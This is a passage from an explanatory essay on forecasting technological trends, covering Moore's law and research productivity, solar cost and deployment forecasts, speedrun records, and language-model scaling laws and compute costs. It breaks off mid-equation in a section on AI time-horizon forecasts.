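The economist Brad DeLong objected to the comparison itself in *Must-Read* (2017), a reply to an early draft of the study, which put the rise in effort at 25-fold. He counted 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which would make chips about 32 million times as dense. The first doubling took chips from one to two times the original density, and the next would take them from 32 million to 64 million times. He did not find it surprising that the later doubling needed 25 times as many researchers. His count is somewhat high, since doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 gives about a 3-million-fold increase, but his argument works equally well with the smaller number.

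Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) quantify the same objection in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Chips gained transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold. The same data imply an 18-fold fall if each idea adds a fixed percentage instead.

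The two results are compatible. With φ at 0.8, each successive gain of a given percentage takes more effort because φ is below 1, while each extra transistor takes less because φ is above 0. The critics are right that the data don't make a percentage gain the natural unit of an idea. Bloom and colleagues had already conceded this, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But Moore's law describes doublings, so a forecaster extending it needs to know how much research effort each doubling takes.

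The choice of unit matters more when comparing fields. Guzey and colleagues point out that the study measures growth in crop yields in percentages and medical progress in years of life saved, although both yields and life expectancy have grown roughly linearly. They also note that weeds and pests become resistant to existing chemicals, so some farm research only prevents yields from falling. The economists replied that linear growth supports their case, because if rapidly growing research produces only linear gains, exponential growth is clearly getting harder.

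Scott Alexander goes further than DeLong and argues that steady progress from exponentially growing effort should be the default assumption about science. If he is right, the 18-fold rise is not a sign that chip research has gone wrong or is nearly exhausted. But progress still depended on the added effort, so anyone who predicted in 1971 that density would double every two years until 2014 was also implicitly predicting that companies would pay for much more research.

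### Whether the study counted the right research

Guzey and colleagues also tried to show that the measured rise could disappear. They took four steps:

| Adjustment | Rise in effort afterwards |
|---|---|
| Leave out research unrelated to semiconductors | 8-fold |
| Assume half of the remaining research has nothing to do with density | 4-fold |
| Assume the best researchers left for software, so the average one has a quarter as many ideas | None |
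| Assume older, more bureaucratic firms make research twice as hard | Effort halves |

Only the first step uses data on the chip companies, and the economists had already published that 8-fold estimate themselves. The second is plausible. The study's broader count includes Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but pay other companies to make them, and much of the industry works on sensors, power supplies and other products for which density matters little. The third assumes a large loss of talent, and the fourth gives a reason why research became less productive, so it doesn't show that productivity held up. A forecast of the cost of the next doubling would also have to account for the loss of talented staff.

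Guzey and colleagues call it extremely unlikely that the research effort stayed constant. Their exercise shows that the size of the increase is uncertain. The economists responded by asking whether anyone really thought that the same number of equally good researchers had worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005.

A narrower count also shows research effort rising. On his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón counted only the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and suppliers of manufacturing equipment, leaving out firms that only design chips. Their research spending, divided by wages, rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015. Ricón thought this agreed with the study's lowest estimate, but his figure covers 20 years and the study's covers 43, so his implies a much faster yearly rise, of about 10%. TSMC's growing share of the industry may explain part of the difference.

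Researchers also disagree about why research productivity fell. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked patents to census records for American firms from 1977 to 2021. They found that patents per dollar of research rose. A 1% increase in a firm's research budget was associated with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more by 2016. Firms with more new patents also continued to grow faster. Growth unrelated to firms' own patents weakened, which suggests that something other than a shortage of ideas slowed economic growth.

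This weakens the claim that ideas are running out across the economy, but it doesn't overturn the chip result, because a company can win more patents per dollar while each patent adds less to chip density. Fort and colleagues also warn that an economist can make the research equation match any record by choosing a different β for each industry and period. A forecaster should therefore treat the 0.2 for chips as a summary of 1971 to 2014, and the value could change if the industry changes its methods.

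### Predictions that the doubling would end

Gordon Moore himself made the best early prediction of a slowdown. In 1965 he had expected the number of components on a chip to double every year and reach about 65,000 by 1975. The actual doubling time over that decade was about 17 months, according to a 2005 history from the Electrochemical Society. In 1975 Moore attributed the growth to smaller components, larger chips and cleverer layouts. He thought designers would exhaust the gains from cleverer layouts within four or five years while the other two continued, as Semiconductor Digest recounts, and he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years. The Electrochemical Society calls this forecast extremely accurate. Moore predicted the slowdown correctly because he knew which source of growth would run out and roughly how much it had contributed.

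Predictions that progress would stop completely often relied on the limits of optical lithography, the process that uses light to print circuits on silicon. Finer patterns need light of shorter wavelength, which is harder to produce and control. Developers of a rival X-ray process assumed that light could not print details smaller than 0.25 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Around 1997, the computer magazine Byte put the limit at about 0.1 microns in *Limits of Computing*. According to SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, optical methods eventually reached about 0.014 microns, although by then such figures were partly names for chip generations. As early as 1994, the management scholar Rebecca Henderson was writing in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* about how the technology had lasted longer than expected.

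For decades, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could raise clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, without overheating the chip. Wikipedia's article *Moore's law* dates the end of this relationship to the mid-2000s. Clock speeds then levelled off, while transistor counts kept rising and manufacturers put several processors on each chip. A prediction in 2000 that computers would soon stop getting faster would have held for clock speed but not for transistor counts.

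Later warnings came from inside the industry. In 2012, Scientific American's *Moore's Law* reported that even optimists, including Moore, expected possible trouble in about ten years. The Conversation's *Moore's Law is 50 years old but will it continue?* reports that by 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, was saying the interval between generations had become closer to two and a half years than two. Doubling every two and a half years instead of every two cuts the gain over ten years from 32-fold to 16-fold. When the chipmaker GlobalFoundries stopped developing its next generation of chips in 2018, Blank's *The End of More* (2018) declared the era of Moore's law over. Two years later, according to Data Center Knowledge, Shekhar Borkar of Qualcomm told a supercomputing conference that it was not over.

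They could disagree partly because "Moore's law" had come to refer to several quantities. Ricón found in 2020 that transistor counts were still rising exponentially while other measures of chip progress had slowed. Microsoft's *The end of Moore's law?* describes computing and storage as getting cheaper every year even though each new manufacturing process costs more to develop, because companies spread that cost over more chips. A prediction that Moore's law will end can't be scored unless it specifies which quantity it means (density, speed or price) and what growth rate would count as an end.

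### How long the effort could keep growing

For chips, the input behind the trend was research effort, and it grew by about 6.8% a year. The research equation shows what would happen to the doubling time if that growth slowed, assuming that β stays at about 0.2:

| Growth of research effort | Doubling time at first | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% a year | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
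| 3.4% a year | 2 years | 2.6 years | 3.0 years |
| None | 2 years | 3.4 years | 4.7 years |

Even if companies had held their research effort constant, density would have risen about 14-fold over the following ten years, compared with 32-fold on the old trend. A forecaster who watched only transistor counts might have taken years to notice the slowdown.

The effort could also grow for a long time before it ran out of people. Suppose chip research employs one skilled worker in a thousand and the skilled workforce grows by 2% a year. If the research effort grew by 6.8% a year, it would take about 96 years to employ one skilled worker in ten. Money may run short sooner, since companies have to sell enough chips to pay for each new generation. GlobalFoundries withdrew from making the most advanced chips, which left TSMC and Samsung as the only contract manufacturers still making them.

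Other trends depend on inputs that grow much faster. The laboratory whose spending grew tenfold every two years, for example, could not keep that up for sixteen years. Both the laboratory and the chipmakers face diminishing returns, but a forecaster has much more reason to expect the laboratory's trend to slow within a decade or two.

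## Solar panels, speedruns and other records: how past forecasts fared

Moore's law is a single case, and it is famous because it lasted. To judge how far to trust steady trends in general, a forecaster needs data on many technologies and a fair way to score predictions about them. Hindcasting scores a forecasting rule by applying it to the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened next.

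*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) scored 6,391 forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. Each forecast used only six consecutive years of costs and extended up to 20 years ahead.

### A trend with accumulating shocks

Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then

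y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise

The drift μ is the trend, so a μ of −0.10 means that costs fall by about 10% a year. The noise is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks in a random walk are permanent, so after a year of unexpectedly high prices, the forecast starts again from the higher price. Many analysts instead draw a straight line through the logarithms of the costs and treat each deviation as temporary, so their forecasts return to the old line.

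The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes and extends that rate t years ahead. Her expected squared error is

K² (t + t²/m)

The t term comes from future shocks, each of which adds K² to the expected squared error. The t²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. An average of m noisy yearly changes has an expected squared error of K²/m, and a mistake in the yearly rate grows in proportion to the horizon, so its square grows with t². The two terms are equal when the forecaster looks as many years ahead as she has years of data. Beyond that, misjudging the trend adds more to the expected squared error than future shocks do.

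The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for the carry-over and chose its value, 0.63, to match the errors. That choice partly explains the agreement, but the same value worked for every horizon from one year to 20.

Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias towards overestimating or underestimating progress, which favours the trend prior. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, as the diminishing-returns prior would suggest, although few records were long enough to test this. Forecasts also became more accurate as they used more years of past data, up to 16. This suggests that improvement rates did not change often, since older data would otherwise have been misleading.

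### Solar prices, and what a short record costs

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Over the previous 33 years their price had fallen by about 10% a year, with K at 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents.

The quantity t + t²/m is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8, and multiplying it by K² gives 0.58. The correction for carried-over shocks raises this to 1.07, so the standard deviation of the log price is about 1.03. The 95% range for the 2030 price runs from 2 cents to $1.13, and there is a 5% chance that modules will cost at least as much as they did in 2013.

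The range widens quickly with fewer years of data. The table shows forecasts of the solar price ten years ahead, all with a median of 30 cents. The figures take into account that a short record also gives a poor estimate of K, and they are only approximate for the shortest records.

| Yearly changes observed (m) | t + t²/m | 95% range after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 13.0 | $0.07 to $1.33 |
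| 16 | 16.3 | $0.05 to $1.69 |
| 8 | 22.5 | $0.03 to $2.79 |
| 5 | 30.0 | $0.02 to $5.85 |

Records of AI progress belong in the lower half of this table. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) has nine yearly observations for language modelling and 12 for image classification, or eight and 11 yearly changes.

Technologies that improve faster are also noisier. Among the 53 technologies, K was on average 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a quantity that doubles every year (a rate of 0.69), this gives a K of about 0.55. A forecast based on eight yearly changes then has a median of an 8-fold improvement after three years, but only a 50% chance that the result will fall between 3-fold and 22-fold.

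This range is probably too pessimistic for AI, because a record score, unlike a cost, can't get worse. A smooth AI series would justify a smaller K, but eight years of data is too little to establish that a series is smooth.

### Trends over time and trends over production

Moore's law, in the general sense that Farmer and Lafond use, relates cost to time. Wright's law relates it to cumulative production, the number of units ever made. T. P. Wright studied aircraft in 1936, and the rule that bears his name is that each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by the same percentage. In logarithms,

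change in cost = ω × change in cumulative production + noise

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates ω at −0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 23%. Returns to production diminish steeply, because each further 23% cut requires the industry to make as many modules as it has ever made. The price can still fall steadily over time if production grows exponentially.

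Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts of both laws on 51 technologies. They report that the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size "in the vast majority of cases", but don't give a percentage. Wright's law did slightly better, but the test supplied it with the true future production figures, which no real forecaster has.

The laws agree because cumulative production usually grows at a nearly constant rate r. Wright's law then predicts that log cost will change by ωr every year, which is a trend over time with slope μ = ωr. For solar modules, ωr is −0.1209 and the directly measured μ is −0.1213. Cumulative production grows much more smoothly than yearly output. If output grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies less than a quarter as much as that of output.

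If both laws predict cheaper solar power, a forecaster therefore has little more evidence than if she had used only one. An unexpected change will usually make both forecasts wrong in the same direction.

The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved, the price would still fall to 30% of its starting level in ten years under Moore's law, but only to 55% under Wright's law. The correlation between production and cost may arise partly because cheaper panels sell better, so choosing between the laws requires a view about cause. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the causal link. They also cite a study of fields in which costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

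### Solar deployment

Forecasts of solar installations have a worse record than forecasts of solar prices. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. *Creating Agent-Based Energy Transition Management Models That Can Uncover Profitable Pathways* (Hoekstra, Steinbuch and Verbong, 2017) compared the solar scenarios in the 2002 to 2016 editions with actual installations. Installations kept growing, so each new edition started from a higher level, but each showed them stagnating from then on.

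The 2010 edition expected less than 10 gigawatts (billion watts) of new solar capacity a year. According to the German broadcaster DW, this implied a world total of about 85 gigawatts by around 2017, but the actual total was about 400. An IEA scenario that Hoekstra and colleagues examined had capacity rising from 228 gigawatts in 2015 to 1,800 in 2050, or about 45 gigawatts a year, when factories could already make more than 75 gigawatts of panels a year. *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (pv magazine, 2018) reported that the 2018 edition's main scenario had yearly installations declining until 2035. Installations were about 99 gigawatts in 2017, and the research firm BloombergNEF later put the figure for 2021 at 160 to 209.

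The agency's defence is that its scenarios are not forecasts, as a critic paraphrases it in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). Its main scenario assumed only the policies governments had committed to and seemed likely to carry out, so new subsidies could make it too low even if the agency had judged the technology correctly. That can't be the whole explanation, because commercial forecasts were also too low. In 2019 BloombergNEF expected between 124 and 157 gigawatts for 2021, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, and even the top of that range was below BloombergNEF's own later estimate.

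The IEA's model is proprietary, so the cause of its error is hard to establish. In one explanation cited by Hoekstra and colleagues, the model assumed little growth, which implied little learning and therefore high prices. Under Wright's law, such a mistake sustains itself because the high prices then justify the assumption of little growth. One IEA scenario had large solar plants costing $1 per watt in 2030, a price that American plants had already reached by 2017.

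Extending the exponential would have failed too. Solar capacity had grown by an average of 43.3% a year for 26 years. Continuing at that rate from 400 gigawatts in 2017 would have meant about 510 gigawatts of new panels in 2021, more than twice BloombergNEF's highest estimate. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the amount of solar power deployed as growing at the same rate every year, but between 2017 and 2021 yearly installations grew more slowly than before, by about 13% to 21% a year.

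Farmer and Lafond made a similar extrapolation, calculating that solar energy would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing by 42.5% a year. They presented this as a point of comparison and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to deviate systematically from an exponential trend. Solar power is therefore evidence against predicting an immediate plateau, but it supports the trend prior less strongly than its reputation suggests.

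### Trends that flattened

Airspeed did reach a plateau. The SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, set the current record for a crewed jet in 1976, at about 3,530 kilometres an hour. By then the record had been rising for about 70 years, so the Lindy rule would have given it an even chance of rising for another 70. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, it stopped partly because nobody would pay for a successor, which a forecaster could not have inferred from the speed record alone.

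The cost of building coal plants fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond point out that the cost of making electricity cleaner and safer has affected the price of both coal and nuclear power. A technology's measured progress can stop when society starts to demand something new from it, even though engineers are still improving it.

Fuel also limits how cheap coal-fired electricity can get. Coal costs about as much today as it did in 1890, after inflation, and makes up roughly 40% of the electricity's cost. If plants became free to build and run, the electricity would still cost about 40% of what it does now, unless plants also burned less fuel. As the other parts of a technology get cheaper, the part that doesn't improve makes up more of the total cost and slows its decline.

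Experts were too optimistic about nuclear power, the opposite of their mistake with solar. For several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. An extrapolation of nuclear output made in 1980 would also have been far too high. Teske's *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000 2020* finds that the IEA overestimated nuclear power and fossil fuels while it underestimated renewables. Its errors seem to come more from expecting the existing energy system to persist than from a general distrust of exponential growth.

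### Testing diminishing returns on world records

Diminishing returns can also serve as a forecasting rule in their own right. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, tested such a rule on speedruns, in which players compete to finish a video game as quickly as possible. Their data covered 1,731 world records in 25 categories, where a category is a game with a particular set of rules. In their model, the size of the nth improvement follows a power law:

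log(size of nth improvement) = α + β log(n) + noise

The size of an improvement is the logarithm of the ratio of the old record time to the new one. Improvements stay the same size if β is zero and shrink if it is negative. The estimate was about −0.93, which makes the tenth improvement about 12% as large as the first.

In the model, each category has its own α and β, with all the αs drawn from one bell curve and all the βs from another. Data from the other categories therefore helps estimate α and β for a category with few records. Erdil and Sevilla fitted this model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the size of the 1,481 later improvements.

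| Forecasting rule | Average error | Error when large misses count more |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.768% | 3.332% |
| Weighted average of recent improvements | 0.678% | 3.319% |
| Power law fitted to each category alone | 0.615% | 3.221% |
| Power law with shared parameters | 0.591% | 3.203% |

Every test case was a new record, so the rule that predicts no improvement was always wrong. The moving average is a stronger baseline and the closest thing in the test to a trend prior, because it predicts that the next improvement will resemble the recent ones. The shared power law's average error was 13% lower than the moving average's, although it used only ten records per category while the moving average used every record before the one being forecast.

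When large errors are weighted more heavily, the advantage shrinks to about 3%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). A few very large improvements dominate that measure, and none of the rules predicted them well. In a more realistic test, Erdil and Sevilla also predicted when records would fall, using a power law fitted to each category separately. Their error eight weeks ahead was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for assuming the record would stand.

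They then applied the model to machine-learning benchmarks, using results up to November 2021. They converted error rates to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so that a fall of one percentage point from 2% to 1% counts as a large gain. For 254 benchmarks, they left out the latest improvement and predicted its size from the earlier ones. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for predicting no improvement. Few benchmarks had enough records for a good moving average, so here the power law beat only the weak baseline of no improvement. They also couldn't tell from the data whether improvements shrink by a power law or exponentially.

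For the benchmarks, β was about −0.57, so the tenth improvement was about a quarter the size of the first. The improvements add up to a finite total, and the record approaches a floor, only if β is below −1. Erdil and Sevilla took the benchmarks' higher value as weak evidence that scores were still far from the best possible. They also thought that most benchmarks had some error that no system could remove, and expected progress to change as systems approached it. Douglas and Verstyuk note that modern systems already get perfect scores on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits.

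The n in the model counts records, not years, so the result is compatible with steady progress if records come more often. With β at −0.57, steady progress would require the number of records to grow about fivefold each time the elapsed time doubled. Erdil and Sevilla also show that if people broke records by making random attempts at a constant rate, each wait for a new record would be about 2.7 times as long as the last. The actual gaps stayed constant or lengthened slowly, so either people were making many more attempts or the attempts were getting better. Growing research effort had similarly kept chip density on its trend.

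### Sudden jumps

The model's 95% range for any given improvement is wide, with the top about 54 times the bottom. Erdil and Sevilla calculate that about one in fifty improvements should be ten times the size of recent ones. If improvements are independent, a benchmark that improves ten times has about an 18% chance of at least one such jump. The observed errors are consistent with this, since about 2% of the predictions were wrong by a factor of 7.4 or more.

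A single large jump is weak evidence that diminishing returns have ended, because a model with diminishing returns already allows for such jumps. A lasting change of pace would be stronger evidence. A few of the speedrun categories switched from slow to faster progress, and none clearly did so twice. Erdil and Sevilla left these switches out of their model because there were too few to study.

### The trends nobody plotted

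These tests share a bias. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. They judged this from each technology's whole record, including the years to be forecast, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. They checked their results by removing half of the remaining technologies at random, but this can't show the effect of dropping the first 13.

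The original 66 were not a random sample either. Farmer and Lafond used whatever published data they could find, and Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their similar set probably has a strong sample bias. Many of the chemicals come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so those data series end just before the oil shocks of the 1970s, which could have reversed some of the trends. Erdil and Sevilla similarly included only speedrun categories with at least 50 records, which excludes games whose players ran out of improvements early.

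Selective publication can make trends look much more reliable than they are. Suppose 100 technologies have each improved steadily for five years, and over the next ten years 60 of those trends continue and 40 stall. Researchers later publish cost records for 80% of the technologies that kept improving but only 20% of those that stalled, because stalled trends seem less interesting. The published set then contains 48 trends that continued and 8 that stalled, so anyone who counts them will conclude that trends continue 86% of the time, when the true rate is 60%.

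Nobody knows the real publication rates, so a forecaster can't apply this correction directly to the 53 technologies. But she should start with a lower probability that a trend will continue than the published hindcasts suggest, and expect the gap to be larger for long horizons, where only the longest records remain. The bias also affects anecdotes about forecasting. Critics chose the solar projections, for example, because they were so wrong.

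A fairer reference class would use a rule based only on what people knew at a fixed past date to select every technology that looked promising then. For AI, that would mean taking every benchmark and capability measure in use in a year such as 2019 and following it from then on, including those that researchers later abandoned.

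## Computing power in chess and language models

Cost records and world-record times show only how output changed, so a forecaster has to infer the effort behind them. With computers, she can often measure an input too, namely computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered data on both performance and computing power in five fields. In each field, every tenfold increase in computing power came with about the same gain in performance.

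| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Elo is a rating system for games in which a player rated 242 points above her opponent should score about 80% of the available game points. From 1957 to 2019, the computing power used by chess programs grew about 38% a year, or tenfold every seven years. If each tenfold increase adds 242 Elo points, the programs should have gained 34 points a year, which is close to their actual gain of 37.6.

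### Why exponential input bought linear output

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and judges the resulting positions. If each player has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes a million. Looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much computation but makes the program stronger by a roughly constant amount. Weather models have the same problem. They divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. Forecasters would like blocks one kilometre wide, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing power.

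The result also depends on the scale used to measure skill. Elo is logarithmic, so a 242-point gain always multiplies a player's odds of winning by about four. Measured in odds, chess programs improved exponentially. The choice of units mattered for chips too, where adding one more transistor got easier while doubling the number of transistors got harder.

The last column of the table doesn't show how much of the progress computing power caused. Programs improved over the same decades as hardware, so the regression counts some gains from better programming as gains from computing power. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, expected hardware ten times as fast to add only 200 points. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, several years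 before Deep Blue did. They defend the causal claim by pointing to engineers' own experiments. For example, a weather agency can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that computing power helps, but they don't establish that it accounts for 88% or 94% of the progress.

Two of the results rest on little data. The protein estimate comes from five systems, and the oil estimate comes from BP alone because the researchers had too few observations for two other companies and distrusted the data for a third.

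### Scaling laws for language models

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An average loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

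A scaling law describes how the loss falls as developers use more computing power, usually shortened to compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A C^(−α)

where C is compute, and A and α are positive constants. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, L − L∞, is the reducible loss.

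*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of α, about 0.05 across eight orders of magnitude of compute. With that exponent, multiplying compute by ten multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Each halving therefore takes 8.6 years if compute grows fivefold a year, or 20 years if it doubles each year.

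These exponents are now history. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula with no floor, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) points out, and later studies added one because it fits better. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted the "Chinchilla" law, named after the model they built with it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and got a different fit. They traced the difference to rounded parameters and a fitting program that had stopped too early. Confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

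Compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If developers divide it optimally between the two, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). This exponent is −0.15 with Hoffmann's parameters and −0.18 with the corrected ones. With the corrected exponent, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, and halving the loss takes a 49-fold increase instead of a millionfold one.

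That looks like a great improvement, but most of the loss now counts as irreducible. The corrected parameters give the following results for training runs of different sizes, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic):

| Training compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Cut in total loss from the next tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.49 | 2.31 | 7% |
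| 10^22 | 0.32 | 2.14 | 5% |
| 10^23 | 0.21 | 2.03 | 4% |
| 10^24 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 2% |

Under the 2020 law, every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the total loss by 11%. Under the newer law, the cut is smaller and shrinks with each further increase. Whether the newer law shows better or worse returns than the 2020 law depends on whether one measures the reducible loss or the total. The last row extrapolates beyond the largest models used in the fit.

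Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a form that combines features of both laws and usually extrapolates better. On one dataset, its error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the Chinchilla law's when both were fitted to a reduced set of training runs, but the two errors were almost equal with the full set. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) relates the difficulty to the Rashomon effect, in which quite different parameter values fit the same data about equally well. Sandberg and colleagues found a similar problem with the ceilings of S-curves. Forecasters can trust these laws to predict somewhat larger models of the same kind, but the exponents are a poor basis for forecasting across many orders of magnitude.

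### Ord's argument that the returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) that people have misread the scaling laws as good news. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required under the 2020 law rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the compute it needs rises that steeply. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and Ord notes that in most areas of life people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement.

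Better algorithms don't change Ord's view. He cites estimates that compute grew fourfold a year while algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Such improvements divide the compute needed by a constant without changing the exponent. This is a fair criticism of the technology, but it matters less for a forecast over time. If algorithms cut the compute needed threefold every year, the effect on the trend is the same as multiplying the yearly growth factor of compute by three. Ord himself considers progress over time impressive, even though he doesn't think the same of progress per unit of resources.

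His forecast follows from the limits on spending. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he wrote that added compute will contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020. He expected progress to slow a little in 2026 and appreciably from 2027. Companies still had room to expand reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. They could increase the compute for it about tenfold before it matched the compute for pre-training, the initial training on text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He also allowed that a new way of using compute might take over, starting a new S-curve of progress as the previous one levelled off.

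The commenter Ben West asked whether steady progress through 2026 would be evidence of such a new S-curve. It would be weak evidence at most, because Ord, like the earlier model of a late bend, predicted only a small slowdown that year. Results from 2027 and 2028 will be a much better test of his forecast.

### Small gains in loss and large gains in usefulness

Ord's critics can accept his arithmetic and still doubt that loss is the right measure. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps finishes the job 37% of the time, while one with a 0.5% error rate finishes it 61% of the time and one with a 0.1% error rate finishes it 90% of the time. Lowering the error rate by less than one percentage point makes an unreliable tool useful. Loss doesn't translate directly into mistakes per step, so the example shows only that small gains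 in accuracy can matter a lot.

According to an older report by CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. By extrapolation, $1 billion would reach about 80% and $1 trillion only 90%. But record pass rates had already exceeded those numbers because users had found better ways to apply existing models, so a forecast based on training budgets alone would have been far too pessimistic. CSET added that small improvements might "unlock" valuable capabilities.

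It is less clear whether the gains in usefulness can pay for the compute. OpenAI published charts in which its compute and its revenue both roughly tripled each year, and suggested that the growth in compute drives the growth in revenue. Ord doubted this, since it would mean that revenue rises in proportion to compute while loss barely moves. He thought it more likely that rising revenue determined how much compute the company could afford. West raised a version of the economic problem, while considering it too simple to be plausible. In this version, AI work is worth the human wages it replaces, so a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, while the compute bill more than doubles.

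### The cost of running the models

Ord's other concern is inference, the computation needed each time someone uses a trained model. He argues that reinforcement learning improves models largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs. Developers pay for training once, but longer outputs add to the cost of every use. He estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

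Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs and performance, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) that the estimate of 10,000 depends mostly on one OpenAI chart of scores on a mathematics contest. Using 100 times more compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80% for inference and from about 33% to 66% for reinforcement learning. The chart has few data points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from its compute axis. Better training algorithms can also change how much accuracy rises with compute. In one comparison at much smaller scales, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one.

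Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. By December another model needed about 5 million. Each token cost more with the newer model, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. If a task first costs $50,000 and the price falls tenfold a year, it costs $500 two years later.

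This answers the claim that the burden lasts, but each new frontier may still be expensive to reach. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given score had fallen remarkably fast, and that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. Epoch AI adds that cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, which would make the fall in cost look larger than it is.

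Higher running costs can also be harmless if they come from larger tasks, which naturally need more computation. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now take on such tasks, and argues that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending on inference. Extra spending on computation for tasks of the same size would support Ord's worry.

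### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put dates on a possible slowdown. Their output is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the measurements. The model has two equations:

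Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

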